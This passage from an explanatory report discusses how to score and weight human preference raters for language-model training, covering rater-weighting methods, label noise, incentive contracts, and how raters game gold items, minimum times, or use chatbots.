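HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the team used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater. The six positions differed in their scoring habits, and their reliability scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. But labels in the same position may come from different people on different comparisons, so RGPO's gains on this dataset are weak evidence for weighting individual raters.

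MultiPref does identify its raters, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The team found that most of those below 0.4 had labelled very few comparisons, so their low scores reflected a lack of evidence more than poor work. Starting each rater's estimate at a typical rater's accuracy, as with the beta distribution described earlier, would reduce this problem.

The score also penalises people who avoid ties. Someone who always identifies the better response but never calls a tie has an accuracy of 1 when the first response is better, 1 when the second is better and 0 for true ties, which averages 0.67. The average rater in MultiPref scored 0.646.

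### Updating rater scores during training

RGPO settles its labels and weights before training. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, put Crowd-BT's formula inside the training itself, so the language model and the rater scores change together. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability *p*, and the rater's estimated accuracy is *a*, the probability that the label is right is

$$w = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

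The training loss counts the label with weight *w* and the opposite label with weight 1 − *w*. The method estimates each rater's accuracy as the average *w* of their labels and updates this estimate gradually from batch to batch.

Suppose the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.27. If the rater is 90% accurate, *w* is 0.77 and the label still counts mostly as given. If the rater is 60% accurate, *w* is 0.36 and the pair counts mostly for the other response. This method can therefore correct a comparison that only one person labelled, but it relies on the model's current estimate to do so. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence.

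With a separate accuracy for each of MultiPref's 227 raters, the method raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral-7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. But it produced similar gains on data with no rater identities, where it gave every label the same accuracy. Llama's win rate rose from 40.8% to 44.1% and Mistral's from 28.5% to 35.5%. The improvement on MultiPref may therefore depend little on knowing who gave each label. Training on MultiPref with one shared accuracy would help test this.

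The Mistral result also depended on the settings for starting accuracy and update speed. The seven other settings the team tried all beat ordinary DPO, but they averaged 31.3%, a gain of about three points instead of seven.

### Filtering labels without scoring raters

Many teams drop doubtful labels and weight the rest equally. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) used the same filter as the later *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which takes the three labels closest to each other and drops the comparison if they span more than two points. For example, if the labels were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the team would drop the comparison.

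This limit removed 10% of comparisons. Together with keeping only the closest labels, it raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Dropping another 22%, whose average label rounded to zero, raised it to 0.878. Removing disagreements raises kappa whether or not the remaining labels are right. The filter uses only the distance between labels, so it can discard the label of the one rater who noticed a factual error.

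The same team also tested weighting comparisons instead of raters, multiplying the loss by 1, 2 or 3 depending on how strongly people preferred the winner. The average score on RewardBench, a test for reward models, rose from 91.5 to 92.7. Accuracy improved on safety and hard conversations but fell from 97.9 to 96.0 on reasoning. Multiplying the loss can evidently help when the multiplier reflects how clear a preference is. RGPO's multiplier carries some of the same information, because raters agree more on clear comparisons.

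Developers can also correct labels one at a time. Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels in Anthropic-HH that all eight of their reward models contradicted. They also removed some pairs on which few models agreed with the label, because both responses in such pairs were often bad. GPT-4o judged the responses of a Llama-3-8B model trained on the cleaned data to be at least as good as those of one trained on the original data on 77% of 100 prompts. This method works with one label per comparison, but it replaces human judgements with those of reward models, so any preference the models share for long or confident answers can affect the labels.

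### How much harm do wrong labels do?

Weighting raters can only reduce the harm done by bad labels, and in some experiments a moderate number of random errors did little harm. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, reversed different shares of the labels for summarisation and dialogue. Below 30% errors, each additional 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points, but above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Similarly, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models trained with 25% random labels stayed competitive with those trained on clean labels.

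In the coin-toss model, a rater with η = 0.8 is wrong on 10% of clear comparisons. Weights that raised the effective η to 0.9 would halve the error rate to 5%, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments the trained model's performance changed fairly little over that range. Weighting should help most when the data is very noisy.

Harju, Martín-Morató and Mesaros (2024), in *Does Paid Crowdsourcing Still Pay Off?*, asked online workers to identify sounds in audio clips and found that most answers were close to random. Weighting workers by their estimated competence raised the F-score of the combined labels from 21.8 to 31.2. Giving the bottom three quarters of workers the same tiny weight raised it to 34.3, probably because small differences among poor workers' scores were mostly noise. The labels were still unusable because many clips had no reliable worker to give more weight to.

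Test accuracy can change little even when wrong labels damage a reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed labels in Anthropic-HH and trained two reward models on the altered data. Reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. For the smaller model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were wrong. For the larger model, it halved at about 33%. A developer who checked only accuracy might conclude that weighting raters had no effect, even if it had restored much of this gap.

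Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the models lost almost all their signal, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. Reversing every label in a group is harsher than guessing, which gets half of them right. Still, the result raises a concern about scores based on gold items, because they measure accuracy on clear pairs and not on the close ones where errors did the most damage.

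#### Better detection without a better model

Luo and colleagues tested methods that adjust each comparison separately, using a small Qwen model and 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback. Their method, RW-DPO, gives a label full weight unless the model clearly contradicts it, in which case the weight can fall. At a weight of one half the label has no effect, and below that the comparison counts for the other response. The table shows win rates against a model trained without the added errors, so 50% means the two models are equally good.

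| Method | 10% of labels reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Correction for the overall error rate (rDPO) | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Correction by comparison (PLC-DPO) | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Correction by comparison (RW-DPO) | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Correcting individual comparisons worked much better than applying one correction to the whole dataset. But RW-DPO lowered the weight of only about 30% of the labels the team had reversed, along with 11% to 13% of the others, and the team hadn't reversed at least half of the labels it lowered. PLC-DPO was even less precise, spreading its corrections as if at random, yet it produced equally good models.

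Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when the team had not reversed any labels, with win rates of 52.8% for RW-DPO and 53.8% for PLC-DPO. Mistakes already in UltraFeedback could explain part of this gain. The methods may also help mainly by keeping the model from fitting every label too closely. A better model therefore does not prove that a method has found the bad labels or raters.

### Testing a combined score

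None of these experiments trained a model with rater weights that combined gold accuracy, expert agreement and response speed. RGPO scores raters only by how well their labels match other people's, and RE-PO only by how well those labels match the model's predictions.

There is also little evidence that the separate parts of this weighting improve the trained model. Selecting raters by agreement with researchers didn't improve the reward model in OpenAI's summarisation project, and Cai and Li tested their filter for inattentive users only in simulations.

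A direct test would be to train models on the same comparisons under four conditions: equal weights, weights from gold accuracy alone, weights from the full score, and the full-score weights shuffled among raters. If shuffled weights worked as well as the real ones, any gain over equal weights could not have come from identifying better raters. Every condition should keep the same number of pairs, to avoid RGPO's problem with ties.

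The test would need repeated training runs. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gain 80% of the time takes about nine runs per condition. An AI judge might undervalue a model trained on labels weighted toward experts, since Jha found that AI judges agreed more with ordinary raters than with experts. On technical questions, the developer would need specialists to judge at least a sample of the answers.

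## How do raters respond to being scored?

A company can see a rater's score but not how much care went into each label. Once the score affects pay or future work, raters have a reason to raise it. They can do that by taking more care, but also by learning to recognise gold items, waiting before clicking or asking a chatbot which response to pick.

### A model of hidden effort

Economists call the relationship between a company and its raters a principal–agent problem. The company (the principal) wants careful work, but the rater (the agent) has to make the effort. If the company pays a flat fee and never checks the work, a rater who cares only about earning money and avoiding effort has no reason to read anything.

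In the version that Liu and colleagues developed for preference labelling, the company first announces how pay will depend on *n* checked labels. The rater then decides whether to take the job and, if so, chooses a commitment level η. If the rater receives a payment *w*, the two sides end up with

$$U_{\text{rater}} = G(w) - E(\eta), \qquad U_{\text{company}} = \mu(\eta) - w$$

*G* is the value the rater places on money, *E* is the effort of working at level η, and μ is what labels of that quality are worth to the company. Each extra bit of care takes at least as much effort as the last. Raters dislike risk, so they would prefer a certain $500 to an even chance of $400 or $600. They accept the job only if they expect to do at least as well as with their best alternative, which is worth *U*<sub>0</sub> to them.

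If the company could observe η, it would pay just enough to make up for the effort and the lost alternative, so that *G*(*w*) = *E*(η) + *U*<sub>0</sub>. It would then ask for the η that leaves it best off, which can be below full commitment. With the functions that Liu and colleagues use in one calculation, the best level is about 0.94, because the company would have to pay more for the last few points of care than they are worth to it.

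The company sees only how many checks the rater passes. The rater passes each check with probability ½ + *c*η/2, where *c* is 1 for a gold item whose answer is certain, *c̄* for an expert check and 1 − δ for a repeated item.

### A bonus or steady pay?

Suppose a week's labelling takes effort that the rater values at 200η² dollars, and the rater's best alternative is worth $400. The company wants η = 0.9 and checks the work with clear gold items. Ignoring the rater's dislike of risk for now, it can let pay rise steadily with *A*, the share of gold items the rater gets right:

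$$\text{weekly pay in dollars} = 720A - 122$$

A rater who chooses a care level of η = 0.9 expects to get 95% of items right and earn $562, which covers $162 of effort and the $400 the rater could earn elsewhere. Taking more or less care would reduce the rater's expected pay net of effort, so the rater chooses 0.9 whether the company checks 20 items or 10,000.

Many companies would find it simpler to pay a fixed salary plus a bonus for passing a threshold. Suppose the bonus is $300 for getting at least 90% of gold items right, the score expected from someone with η = 0.8. The table shows the η that maximizes the same rater's expected bonus minus effort.

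| Gold items checked | Commitment level the rater chooses | Chance of getting the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.93 | 96% |
| 100 | 0.89 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 99.8% |

With few checks, a rater could easily miss the bonus through bad luck, so the rater does better to aim well above the threshold. More checks make the score more precise, so the rater can save effort by cutting the safety margin. Liu, Cai and colleagues explain that under any fixed threshold, the rater's choice moves towards the threshold as the number of checks grows. To keep the rater at 0.9, the company would have to raise the threshold as it checked more. The rater would then always be working fairly close to it and would sometimes miss the bonus by chance.

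That chance matters because raters dislike risk. If they didn't, one gold item would be enough, and the company could pay $598 for a right answer and charge $122 for a wrong one. Few people would accept those terms without a higher average wage. Liu and colleagues calculated how quickly this extra cost disappears. They compared the company's best achievable result with its result if it could observe effort, and found that for large *n* the gap is proportional to

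$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}} \;\text{ for a threshold bonus}, \qquad \frac{1}{I\,n} \;\text{ for steady pay}$$

Going from 100 checks to 10,000 makes the gap 100 times smaller with steady pay but only about 14 times smaller with a bonus. Liu and colleagues also proved that no other contract can close the gap faster than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of checks. The result depends on raters being able to adjust their effort by small amounts. If they could choose only between a few fixed levels, the gap for a bonus would shrink exponentially.

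The Fisher information *I* measures how much the company learns about η from one check, and equals *c*²/(1 − *c*²η²). At η = 0.9, it is about 5.3 for a gold item whose answer is certain and 0.26 for an expert check with *c̄* = 0.46, the value estimated earlier for the summarisation project. The company would need about 21 such expert checks to learn as much as it does from one gold item.

These rates describe only what happens as *n* becomes large, so they don't show which contract is better for a project with 20 gold items per rater. Steady pay can also be impossible to implement. If the rater's alternative were worth $100 instead of $400, the formula would become 720*A* − 422, and someone who guessed every answer would owe the company $62 on average. Liu and colleagues assume a wide enough range of wages to avoid this problem, but a platform can't normally charge people for working badly.

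The comparison of contracts uses mathematics and calculations, not trials with paid raters, but Hettiachchi and colleagues tested consequences on real people in face-labelling experiments. Testing people both at the start and regularly afterwards kept quality higher than doing only one, and adding warnings and bonuses improved it further. The best version adjusted the testing as people worked and had several tiers of consequences, which are closer to steady pay than a single threshold is.

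Raters scored against a high standard can also quit, as most workers did when Hata and colleagues required high accuracy and showed them their scores.

### Recognising the gold items

Gold items work only while raters can't tell them from the rest. They are expensive to make, so a project usually has few of them and shows each one to many people. *All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) showed how raters could identify them by sharing anonymous records of what they have seen and picking out the items that come up unusually often.

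In their mathematical model of a job with 2,000 ordinary items and 100 gold ones, 50 cooperating raters had a more than 99.9% chance of recognising a gold item, even if each had done only a little work. The team also simulated the attack on records from real crowdsourcing jobs. The model and simulation show that the weakness exists, but not how often raters exploit it.

A larger supply of gold items makes the attack harder because each one repeats less often. Suppose 2,000 ordinary items need three labels each, and the system shows one gold item for every nine ordinary ones. It would then show gold items about 667 times. With 100 gold items, each would appear about seven times, more than twice as often as an ordinary item. With 222, each would appear about three times and wouldn't stand out.

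Entrance tests increase the number of gold items needed. If each rater takes a ten-item gold test and then labels 27 ordinary items, the project needs about 960 gold items to keep the counts equal. If each labels 270, it needs about 300, because fewer people take the test. Keeping raters for longer therefore helps prevent them from recognising gold items. In the model by Checco and colleagues, the chance of recognition a quarter of the way through a job fell below 20% when gold made up more than 16% of the items and the average rater completed 30 items.

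Liu, Cai and colleagues warn against using too few gold items because of this attack. They use a reward model to find candidate gold items, which makes old ones easier to replace. Expert audits of ordinary labels avoid the problem.

### Agreeing without reading

Some systems use no gold labels and instead score raters by how well they agree with one another, as Dawid–Skene does. *Crowd & Prejudice* (2012) analyses what happens when raters know this and want a high score. It shows that such systems can have an equilibrium in which all raters give labels that reveal nothing about the right answer, and no rater would gain by changing their behaviour alone.

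For example, if everyone else always picks the longer response, a rater who reads carefully and picks the shorter one scores lower on agreement, so the safest choice is to pick the longer one too. This result is theoretical, and the paper calls for experiments to test whether real raters behave this way.

### Waiting out the clock

Raters can get around a minimum response time by deciding quickly and then waiting. With the 41-second minimum calculated earlier for the necklace comparison, a rater who guesses after five seconds can wait another 36 before submitting.

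The rule still removes much of the reward for guessing when pay is per label. A guesser who spends five seconds on each label could produce 720 an hour, but at 41 seconds each the maximum is about 88. Since the rater has to spend the time anyway, reading the responses adds less time than before. This advantage disappears if the rater can do other paid work in another window while waiting.

Careful raters who read fast also lose money. Someone who needs only 30 seconds per comparison could label 120 an hour, so waiting until 41 seconds would cut their output and pay by 27%.

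Waiting also makes response times less reliable as data. A rater who sees an obvious answer after ten seconds but waits until 41 seconds to submit it looks the same as one who found the choice harder. Methods that treat quick answers as strong preferences would then treat that rater's preference as weaker than it is. A cluster of times just above the minimum time can show that raters are waiting, but not whether they read the text first.

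### Passing the work to a chatbot

When raters use chatbots, all the measures in a typical quality score become less reliable. A chatbot can answer many clear gold items correctly, its choices may match those of experts and other raters, and it may give the same answer when an item is repeated. Using one can also take long enough to meet a minimum response time. The developer then pays for human judgement but receives an AI model's preferences, which it could have obtained more cheaply itself.

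Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI in their work on OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026), a less direct account, adds that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors check them for AI use. Neither report gives the share of contractors who used AI.

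Surveys provide some figures, but for written answers rather than preference labels. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people in July and August 2025 to answer questions about drones and privacy. Xu and Malkin suspected participants of using a chatbot if they copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted text at least once for every written question, or admitted using one.

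| Platform and version of the survey | People | Suspected chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes, with copying and pasting blocked | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The difference between the platforms is far too large to be chance, although everyone had an approval rate above 98%. The differences within Prolific involve four people at most. Blocking copy and paste seems to have reduced chatbot use, but the usual signs of chatbot use were unavailable, so that figure relies on other signs. Even with copy and paste blocked, 29.4% of people gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation.

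Suspected chatbot users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Of the 46 suspected users, 41 were on Mechanical Turk, so this is largely a comparison between two platforms. Even so, the result doesn't suggest that penalising fast responses would catch chatbot users.

Many researchers nevertheless treat speed as a warning sign of chatbot use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 said they had seen chatbot use. Of those 44, 28 had taken unusually fast completion as a sign of it, and 17 had rejected submissions. These counts depend on what researchers noticed, so they may miss workers who hid their chatbot use well and include workers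 who never used one. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

### Finding copied labels

A preference label is just a click, so it has no writing style to examine. The HelpSteer3-Preference team asked raters to justify their choices, which provides some text. But two human judges in Xu and Malkin's study still missed 11 of the 46 suspects. The browser can record copying, but it can't detect someone photographing the screen.

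*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) looks for information in raters' labels that a chatbot's answers don't contain. The developer has a chatbot label the comparisons and groups them by its answer. Within each group, the method measures how much more often a rater's label matches another rater's label for the same comparison than for a different one.

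Suppose response A is better in 80% of the comparisons where the chatbot chose it, and careful raters always identify the better response. Within this set, two careful raters always agree on the same comparison, but their answers to different comparisons match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so they score 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. A rater who copies the chatbot always answers A, which matches a careful rater's answer 80% of the time whether the comparisons are the same or different. The copier therefore scores zero, whereas ordinary agreement would have given a score of 80%.

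The problem with ordinary agreement also appears in real data. In MultiPref, GPT-4's labels had a stronger statistical relationship with human labels than two experts' labels had with each other. The team replaced some of the dataset's raters with simulated cheats, some copying GPT-4, some guessing and some usually giving the most common label. The new method scored a genuine rater above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods, including Dawid–Skene.

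However, the simulated copiers used the same model as the developer. When the team compared labels from different models, the developer's chatbot accounted for less of the agreement between the copier's labels and human ones. The method may also miss raters who read both responses and then consult a chatbot. Even under favourable conditions, a cheat scored higher than a genuine rater about one time in seven, so a low score is a reason to investigate a rater but not enough to dismiss them.

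### Working under a score

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and loss of access to work among the problems US data workers face. Unclear metrics also hurt the company. In the principal–agent model, pay changes raters' behaviour only because they know how their effort affects their pay. A rater who can't tell why a score fell doesn't know whether to read more slowly, follow the guidelines differently or give up.

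Insecure work can also affect how people label. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") (科技迷M, 2026) describes a worker, under the pseudonym Katya, who had to install monitoring software to work for the data company Mercor. Her project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it had been cancelled. When Mercor offered her a job assessing chatbot conversations, she accepted on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep.

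The account gives no indication that Katya's score caused the cancellation. But people who expect work to disappear have good reason to do as much as they can while it lasts, even when they are too tired to do it well. Scoring them on speed or consistency would then mean blaming them for a problem that the company's scheduling helped to create.

Raters may also struggle to find out what a company has recorded about them. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over its labelling platform Outlier under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. According to *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, an AI-written analysis published by Hetzscholdt (2026), the complaints allege, among other things, extensive tracking, invasive biometric checks and a failure to answer workers' requests for their own data.

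### The case for notice and appeal

The measures described so far are wrong often enough that a company shouldn't cut raters' pay or remove them without notice and a chance to appeal. Notice means telling raters in advance what the company measures and what a low score can lead to, then warning them while they can still improve. In an appeal, a person reviews the evidence and can reverse the decision, as Prolific promises for wrongly rejected work.

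Appeals can improve the scoring as well. If several otherwise accurate raters challenge the same gold item, its official answer is probably wrong. A rater's explanation may reveal a broken timer or an ambiguous guideline that has affected other raters.

The main objection to telling raters how they are scored is that it makes cheating easier. Raters who know the minimum response time can wait before answering, and those who are shown the gold items they missed can warn others. But a company can explain its rules without revealing which items are gold. If an appeal requires it to show one, it can stop using that item. It can also respond to fast answers only with extra checks, so that raters gain little by waiting.

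Accusations of chatbot use are harder to review because a rater can't easily prove they didn't use one. The company could ask accused raters to label a few new comparisons during a call and explain their choices. This would take far less of reviewers' time than checking every rater this way, and it would give raters whose labels are unusual but genuine a chance to show how they work.
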